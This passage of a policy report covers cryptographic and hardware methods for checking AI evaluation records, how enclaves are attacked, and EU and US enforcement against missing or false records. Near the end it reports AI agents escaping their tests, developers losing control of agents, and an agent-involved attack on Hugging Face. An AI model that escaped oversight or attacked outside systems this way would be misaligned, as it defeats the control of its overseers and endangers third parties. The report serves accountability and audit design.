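- The test was a good one.

Cryptography can support all of these except the claim that the test was good.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but if someone changes "lie down and rest" to "call an ambulance" in a transcript, the new hash looks completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the triage firm keeps the hash of a transcript from June, it can check in December whether the developer is showing it the same transcript.

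A hash reveals almost nothing about a long transcript, but anyone who has the hash of a short entry may be able to guess the entry. If the entry is only "pass" or "fail", they can hash both words and see which matches. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose the number only to people who may read the entry.

To show who made a record, the developer adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the contents are true, and anyone who steals the key can sign other files with it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a signature may fail to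 verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid. An archive that has to last ten years therefore needs someone to renew its signatures or timestamps.

For a trusted timestamp, the developer sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The developer then can't write transcripts in December and date them to June. But it could run a test in May, edit the transcripts and have the edited version timestamped in June. An outsider can partly address this by publishing an unpredictable number that the record must include. If the record contains a number published at nine o'clock and has a timestamp from ten o'clock, the developer must have finished it within that hour, although it could still have pasted in older transcripts.

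### How a hash tree works

A developer with a million transcripts could hash the whole archive as one file, but a reader would then need the whole archive to check a single transcript. A hash tree solves this problem. The developer builds one as follows:

1. It hashes each transcript.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000 hashes.
3. It repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.
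4. It signs the root and has it timestamped.

To show the triage firm that one transcript belongs to the set, the developer sends the transcript and the hash it needs as a partner at each of the 20 levels. The firm hashes the transcript, joins the result to the first partner, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If it arrives at the signed root, the transcript was in the set. The partner hashes take up very little space:

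20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

With eight transcripts, for example, the proof for the eighth contains three hashes: one for transcript 7, one for the pair 5 and 6, and one for the group 1 to 4. A proof for any one of the 301 emergency runs would need at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

A root published in advance also strengthens an auditor's random sampling, because the auditor would notice if the developer rewrote a chosen transcript. The developer can also delete a transcript containing a patient's details and keep its hash, so readers can see that the entry existed. But nobody can recover a lost transcript from its hash, and the tree covers only what the developer put into it. If the engineer deletes run 301 before anyone calculates the root, the remaining 300 runs still produce a valid tree.

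### Public logs

A dishonest developer could also sign two roots, one for a run list that includes the bad run and one for a list that doesn't, and show each reader whichever list it preferred. A public append-only log makes this much harder. The log accepts new entries, but nobody can change, remove or reorder the old ones without leaving evidence.

Certificate Transparency already does this for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The authorities that issue certificates submit them to public logs, which return signed timestamps. A hospital can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Browsers such as Chrome generally reject public certificates without evidence of logging, so the authorities have a strong reason to use the logs.

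In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published a more general design called SCITT. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it mainly for software supply chains, but it can hold signed statements about other products. The developer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing a hash-tree proof, which anyone can check offline. Auditors can replay the log to confirm that the service followed its own rules. A statement can consist of just a hash, so the developer doesn't have to give the service any transcripts.

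SCITT doesn't stop developers from registering false statements, or from registering some statements and withholding others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. That rule works for a report that the developer wants the hospital to accept, but not for a failed run that the developer never mentions. The tools are also new. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the companion specification for the service's software interface, was still a draft in May.

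### Hardware that signs what it ran

The methods described so far protect a record after someone has written it. A developer could still test one model and name another in the record. Secure hardware can prevent this by running the test and signing an account of what it ran.

The hardware creates an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave produces an attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software. The chip signs those hashes together with a random number from the reader, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The reader sends data to the enclave only if the hashes match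 those of software the reader trusts. This works only if outsiders can compile the public source code into an identical program. Otherwise they know that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

#### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this idea to safety tests. Their design has three steps:

1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and attests that the small version came from the large one.
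2. The auditor uploads encrypted questions and marking code, and the developer uploads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a log, with hashes of the model, the questions and the code.
3. When a customer sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. It returns the answer with an attestation that links the answer to the audit.

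The prototype was slow because the Amazon enclaves it used couldn't run models on graphics processors (GPUs). It ran a compressed Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%.

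The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its price table suggests this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. At these speeds and prices, 300 simulated emergencies of 5,000 tokens each would take nine days and cost $87 in the enclave, compared with about two hours and $1.80 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

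#### A test of a commercial model

GPU enclaves have since made this practical for at least one commercial model. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues from Google, the evaluation institute AVERI and three other organisations reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The enclave let Google keep its weights secret and AVERI its questions, which came from a private reserve that no model had ever processed. The paper cites NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computation, and legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware.

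The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. Google couldn't remove all its proprietary code from the set-up, so outsiders couldn't inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI's staff marked the answers, so readers also have to trust their marking.

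Other measurements also suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), however, found a clear delay for users and advises operators to measure each model separately. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of support for using several GPUs at once the central limitation, which matters because the largest models don't fit on one. But by August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer system that encrypts the links between GPUs.

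#### Who has the machine?

An attestation is reliable only while the chip's secrets stay protected, because an attacker who extracted a signing key could forge attestations. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The attacks work because current enclaves encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way every time, and fixing this requires changes to the hardware.

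These attacks require physical access, so they are difficult for a stranger but not for a developer that tests a model in its own data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation reports are not tied to a particular cloud provider, so a reader may not even know who has the machine. The triage firm should therefore give more weight to tests run on an independent company's machines.

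### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets the developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, here the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. After the model answers a prompt, the developer computes a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights produce that answer.

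*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extended this to whole evaluations. The developer proves that the model produced each answer. It can then publish all the proofs with the answers, which lets outsiders mark the answers again, or add a proof of the score and keep the answers private. For the triage tests, the firm would probably want the answers, since a proven score could still be the result of lenient marking.

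In 2024 the method was far too slow for commercial language models. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to generate a proof for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters and 142 seconds for an image generator with about a million. Proving one token from nanoGPT, a tiny language model, took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file. NanoGPT took longer than the image generator despite having a quarter of the parameters, because proving time depends mainly on how many operations a model performs.

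Progress since then has been very fast. The table adds results from two November 2026 systems and figures that *DiFR* (2025) collected for two older ones. The figures are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and the newer ones spread their overhead over many tokens.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
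| 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, after 986 seconds of preparation |
| 2025 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds for one token |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second |

#### FlashProve and Sable

The Llama 4 result comes from FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), making the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours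 to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

The triage firm couldn't use FlashProve yet. The firm's four pages of instructions alone would probably exceed the system's 1,024-token limit. FlashProve also proves answers only from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Ordinary models use a different kind of arithmetic, and small rounding differences can change the text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A developer would have to test and serve the whole-number version for the proof to connect the tested model to the one answering patients.

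Sable (Solberg, 2026), the system behind the Qwen result, handles longer conversations but doesn't keep the weights secret. It proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices a model makes between words. A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. At that rate, proofs for all 300 emergencies would cost about $23. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the method currently suits openly available models. The whole-number version of the model used for exactness also made the same first choice as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

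A faster method proves only a random part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to the model's intermediate values in a hash tree and reveals a few of them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using an older system. A single check gives weaker assurance than a full proof, but many checks are likely to catch a developer that cheats often. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

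### What each method proves and costs

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it | Whether the contents are true | Almost nothing |
| Trusted timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Edits before that time | Almost nothing |
| Hash tree | A transcript belongs to a fixed set | Transcripts left out of the set | 640 bytes per proof for a million transcripts |
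| Append-only log | All readers see the same history | False statements, and statements nobody submits | A log service and people who check it |
| Secure hardware | This software ran this model on this test | Physical attacks, a dishonest chip maker, code that nobody inspected | About 48 times the GPU price in the 2025 prototype; a few per cent extra on recent GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this answer | Other runs that the developer doesn't mention | 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve |
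| Full proof without secrecy | The committed model gave this answer | The same, and closed weights may leak | 41 to 50 times the computing time with Sable |

None of these methods shows whether the test suits the hospital's patients.

### What a commitment before testing adds

The developer can close some of these gaps by committing to its test setup before it starts. It would register hashes of the model, cases, settings and marking rules in a public log, along with the planned number of runs. If it also added the run list described earlier to that log as testing proceeded, anyone could see that run 301 had started but had no result.

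This doesn't expose rehearsals that the developer never logs. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. An enclave could have produced a genuine attestation for that version. Outsiders can make rehearsals less useful by choosing the test cases after the developer has committed to a model. They should also supply the random number that determines the model's word choices, because a developer that picks its own can rerun the test with different numbers until the model passes. Supplying the number works fully only when the calculation is exactly repeatable, as it is in Sable.

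A commitment also gives customers a fingerprint for checking whether they received a different model, but they still need evidence of which model answered them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider could substitute a smaller, compressed or modified model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect substitution from the text alone, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. The method must also distinguish cheating from honest differences in undocumented settings, and a provider that switches models for only some requests is harder to catch.

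South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge answers afterwards. The provider would then have to prove that the committed model produced the challenged answer. If the provider had used another model for 5% of answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). This would take far less computation than proving every answer.

Even with an earlier commitment, readers still have to trust the hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the model or the questions.

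When a test is badly chosen, a commitment stops the developer from loosening the marking rules after seeing the answers. If the developer also publishes the plan, a physician can point out before testing starts that the cases include no strokes. Both measures help only if someone competent reads the plan.

### What the triage firm could verify

Suppose the developer gives the firm a signed list of its emergency runs, a log receipt for the list's root, and 20 transcripts with their hash-tree proofs. The record names the tested model, and the API returns a model identifier with every answer. The firm could check several things on an ordinary laptop:

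- the developer's key signed the list;
- the list has not changed since the log accepted it;
- the 20 transcripts belong to the committed set;
- the identifier in the record is the same as the one the API returns.

The matching identifiers are the weakest of these checks. They show that the developer uses the same label in both places, but the label isn't computed from the weights, so the developer could attach it to a different model. The firm also couldn't tell whether the named model wrote the transcripts or whether the developer had left runs out before making the list. It would first have to persuade the developer to supply such a record, because none of the laws described earlier entitles customers to a digitally signed one.

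An attested service could link the test to the answers the firm receives. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs language models in an enclave and publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. If the developer's test record and the service both attested to the same model hash, the firm could check that its answers came from the model that was tested. It would still have to trust the hardware, and the developer would have to offer its model through such a service.

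Meanwhile, the firm could ask the developer to sign every API answer together with the prompt, the time and the model identifier. Signing takes very little computation and reveals no secrets. The developer couldn't later deny having sent the advice under that identifier, though the signature wouldn't prove which weights produced it. If the developer withdrew the test result for one version, the firm could identify the patients who had received advice that the developer had labelled as coming from that version.

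## What can regulators do about missing or false records?

A hash can show that a developer changed a record, but only a regulator or a court can make the developer hand over the original or stop selling the model. The EU and several US states now have some of these powers, though regulators have used few of them so far. For a large developer, the maximum EU fine is hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

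### Five different wrongs

A regulator who asked for the record of the 301 emergency runs could meet any of five problems, which call for different responses.

| Problem | What it might look like | Innocent and guilty explanations | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | The developer kept the score and nothing else | Carelessness; a wish to have nothing to disclose | Disregard the score until the developer repeats the test and keeps the logs |
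| Late record | The file arrives three weeks after the deadline | Overworked staff; time to tidy the file | A new deadline, with a fine for each day missed |
| Incomplete record | The file covers 300 runs | A crash that seemed unimportant; selective reporting | Demand the full run list, then a random sample |
| False record | Someone changed "rest" to "call an ambulance" | A copying error; fraud | Question the people involved and suspend every conclusion that relies on the file |
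| Destroyed record | Someone deleted run 301 after the request arrived | Routine deletion; obstruction | Assume that the run was a failure, and consider prosecution |

A single fixed penalty for missing records would treat an engineer whose disk filled up the same as a manager who erased a bad result. But if regulators are lenient about missing records, a developer with bad results would do best to keep no record of them. Regulators should therefore treat a missing record at least as severely as a record of a failure.

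### The EU's powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission, of which the Office is part, can escalate in four steps:

1. **Request documents.** The Commission can demand the documentation described earlier and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer that replies through lawyers remains responsible for any errors in the reply.
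2. **Test the model.** If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts, as the European Commission's *Article 92* provides. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk.
3. **Restrict the model.** A Commission spokesman, whom Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes, said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.
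4. **Fine the developer.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose the fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaches of the main duties, and negligence is enough. If the developer, without checking, wrongly told the AI Office that it had run 300 emergencies without a failure, the Commission could fine it even though no one meant to deceive.

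A regulator's most useful power against a false record is the power to test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of this access, so the developer can't see which questions the examiners asked. But a new test can't show what happened in the old one. If the Commission's experts found that the model missed strokes, the developer could reply that its own test had gone differently.

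The same rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, but only if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

Time limits could protect a developer that hides a record for long enough. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. A developer that deleted a transcript in 2027 and heard nothing until 2033 might escape a fine, unless the Commission could show that the offence had continued. Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 also begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

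The triage firm can start this process itself. According to Mondaq, downstream providers have a right to complain to the AI Office about a developer's documentation, and the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing any proceedings that its complaint prompted. Complaining is probably much cheaper than a lawsuit. But the firm would be reporting a supplier it depends on, so many firms will complain only when they are ready to switch models.

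#### The scale for high-risk systems

A separate scale of fines will apply to the triage firm and the hospital once the postponed high-risk duties begin. Breaking those duties can cost up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. This maximum applies to providers, deployers and the notified bodies that certify systems, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces the penalty articles. Misleading an authority or a notified body carries a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million. A small company's limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a triage firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for breaking a duty and €100,000 for a misleading answer.

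It seems a mistake to punish a misleading answer less severely than the breach it might conceal. Model developers face the same maximum fine for both offences, which avoids this problem.

### American penalties

SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the violations as failing to publish required documents, making materially false statements about compliance, and failing to report incidents. Customers can't sue under SB 53. The public can't obtain developers' incident reports or internal-use summaries through a records request, because the California Legislature exempted them from the Public Records Act.

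In Illinois, the attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to missing reports, misleading statements, skipped audits, and breaches of the developer's own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, according to the National Law Review. Illinois also has a fine of $1,000 a day, but it concerns a registration form with details such as the company's owners and addresses, so a developer would not incur it for withholding test results.

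New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The negotiations that removed the duty to keep replicable test records also cut these maximums by 90%.

All three laws concern catastrophic risk, so a state would have to use ordinary consumer-protection law against a false claim about emergency advice. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a single case can involve many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, counting hundreds of thousands of communications as violations. An appeal court reduced the total to about $302 million. A state could bring a similar case against a developer that had sent the same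 false test result to thousands of hospitals and patients.

### What a fine is worth to a large developer

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion hides a bad test result, and a regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection:

- with a $1 million cap, 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000;
- with a 3% fine, 0.1 × 0.03 × $20 billion = $60 million.

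Suppose also that hiding the result saves the developer $50 million by avoiding a delay to a release. The last column gives the chance of detection at which the expected fine would equal that gain.

| Maximum | Fine if caught | Expected fine at 10% | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois or New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
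| 1% of turnover | $200 million | $20 million | 25% |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | 8.3% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and a state could allege several violations. However, California would have to allege 500 violations for its expected penalty to reach $50 million. Bad publicity and lost customers might also worry the developer more than any of these fines.

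Small fines can still work when compliance is cheap. If finding and sending a missing file would take $20,000 of staff time, an expected penalty of $100,000 gives the developer good reason to send it. A $1 million cap on fines may therefore be adequate for late or missing paperwork but almost useless against a developer that would lose a product launch by being honest.

#### When honesty costs more than lying

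A request for records can give a developer a reason to lie. Suppose the AI Office asks the same developer for a transcript that would prove a breach of the AI Act. If the developer hands over the transcript, it risks a fine of $600 million. If it sends a doctored version and the Commission finds out, it could face one fine for the breach and another for the lie, for a total of $1.2 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is only $120 million.

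With these fines, honesty costs less than lying only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Under the high-risk scale, where lying adds only 1% of turnover to the fine, the chance would have to exceed 75%. If the chance stayed at 10%, the extra fine for lying would have to exceed $5.4 billion, or 27% of the developer's turnover, to make honesty cheaper, and no legislature is likely to approve a fine that large.

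A large discount on fines for developers that disclose their own breaches would be more practical. If they paid a tenth of the usual fine, disclosure would cost $60 million, while lying would still cost $120 million. The Commission could already move in this direction, because it must consider the nature and gravity of an infringement when it sets a fine. The discount should be available only to developers that come forward before the regulator finds the problem, because otherwise they would wait to see whether they were caught.

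### Sanctions beyond fines

#### Criminal liability

In 1983 a federal jury in Chicago convicted three former officials of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories over fabricated safety studies, about seven years after the FDA uncovered the problems. Criminal law can already apply to some AI records too, because anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a US federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

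The threat of prison deters people whose employer could easily pay a fine for them. But prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when deleting a record takes seconds and looks like routine cleanup. Engineers would also write down less if they feared prosecution for honest mistakes, so criminal liability is best limited to deliberate falsification and destruction of records.

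#### Certification by executives

After accounting scandals such as Enron's, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to personally certify their financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for AI could require the head of safety to certify that the run list is complete and that the published results match the logs.

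A signature makes it harder for an executive to claim that someone else was responsible, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

States can also sue an executive who has not certified anything. In June, Florida named Sam Altman personally in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

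#### No record, no sale

In 2014 researchers found that some Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in official tests. For more than a year Volkswagen gave US regulators technical explanations that didn't account for the difference. The Environmental Protection Agency and its Californian counterpart then made clear they would not certify the 2016 diesel models until the company properly explained the difference. According to the agency's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted only then that it had installed software to cheat the tests.

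This is the best evidence that blocking sales can get a company to tell the truth when questions alone have failed. A blocked launch costs the company more each day, and the company can end the loss by answering. AI regulators would need a narrower version for models already in use, since immediately withdrawing the model a triage desk uses could endanger patients. They could block new versions and sales to new customers until the company provides the records, while existing hospitals keep using the model with extra supervision by nurses.

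#### Exclusion from public contracts

Under US procurement rules, agencies can bar a company from federal contracts for falsifying or destroying records, usually for no more than three years. Governments could apply this kind of rule to AI developers without a new law. A ban would have little effect on a developer with few government customers, and officials might hesitate to bar a major supplier because their own departments would lose access to its model.

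#### Whistleblowers

If an engineer saw a colleague delete run 301, the engineer's testimony might be the only evidence that the run existed. SB 53 allows covered employees to sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who tests a model's medical advice might not qualify. In Europe, the AI Office has launched a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

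Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an engineer to report a company when their shares in it are worth millions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The engineer would receive $60 million from a $600 million fine at the lower rate. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not exceed the threshold. Large rewards can also attract weak or malicious reports, so the regulator would need staff to sort them.

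#### Penalties for auditors

If auditors lose nothing by approving a false record, developers will prefer the auditors who check the least. The EU can fine notified bodies for failing in their duties. Auditors would probably fear losing the right to work most, but the state can impose that sanction only if auditors need a licence that it can revoke.

### Two laws with little enforcement

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary, and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

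The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit had broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so those with no published audit might be breaking the law or might not need an audit. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Boeing's missing door-plug record created the same ambiguity.

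The city's enforcement agency mainly waited for complaints. It received only two in about two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, just as a stroke patient won't know that a developer discarded a test run. A regulator of evaluation records therefore can't rely on victims to report violations.

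US law also requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, generally within a year of the trial's main completion date. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for 41%. The FDA had not fined anyone, and it issued its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021.

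High maximum fines evidently achieve little if nobody expects to pay them. But most of these sponsors did eventually report. Outsiders could name those that hadn't, because sponsors register their trials in advance. New York City has no comparable list of hiring tools. This contrast is another reason to require AI developers to log each test before it starts.

The two laws are imperfect comparisons because a regulator can question each of the handful of frontier developers directly, instead of choosing among thousands of employers or trials. An AI regulator with a small staff might therefore do better than these agencies did, at least with the largest companies.

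### Enforcement against AI developers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August; Mätzler is more likely to be right because he works for a firm that represents model developers in the EU. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

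The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many times AI agents had escaped from their tests and which of these incidents had affected Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents had been doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Regulators gain little from demanding records of an incident that was never noticed or logged.

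Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that an unreleased model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, while many of the Act's duties concern models on the market. A group of civil-society organisations has urged EU leaders to take every available step, including fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they also want the EU to develop the ability to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. This second request may matter more, because the Commission can hardly fine a developer for a false answer it cannot detect.

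#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the United States, the dispute over records has already reached a court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

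California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

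OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. It also points to the technical report it published and the independent one it commissioned. No court has yet tested either account. Both could be partly right, because a company can publish a long report and still withhold the logs needed to check it.

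California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law. It is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

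The lawsuit might also produce the missing records. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before those documents became public.

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which would make any later deletion much harder to explain as routine. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Florida has asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

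### California's November recommendations

Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Newsom released the recommendations that include state licences for auditors. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, comes from California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Legislators could introduce bills based on it from 7 December.

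Several of the proposals would change who sees a developer's records and how soon:

- **Unredacted findings.** The licensed auditors would give state regulators their findings without redactions, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains.
- **Faster incident reports.** Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
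- **More whistleblowers.** The existing protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
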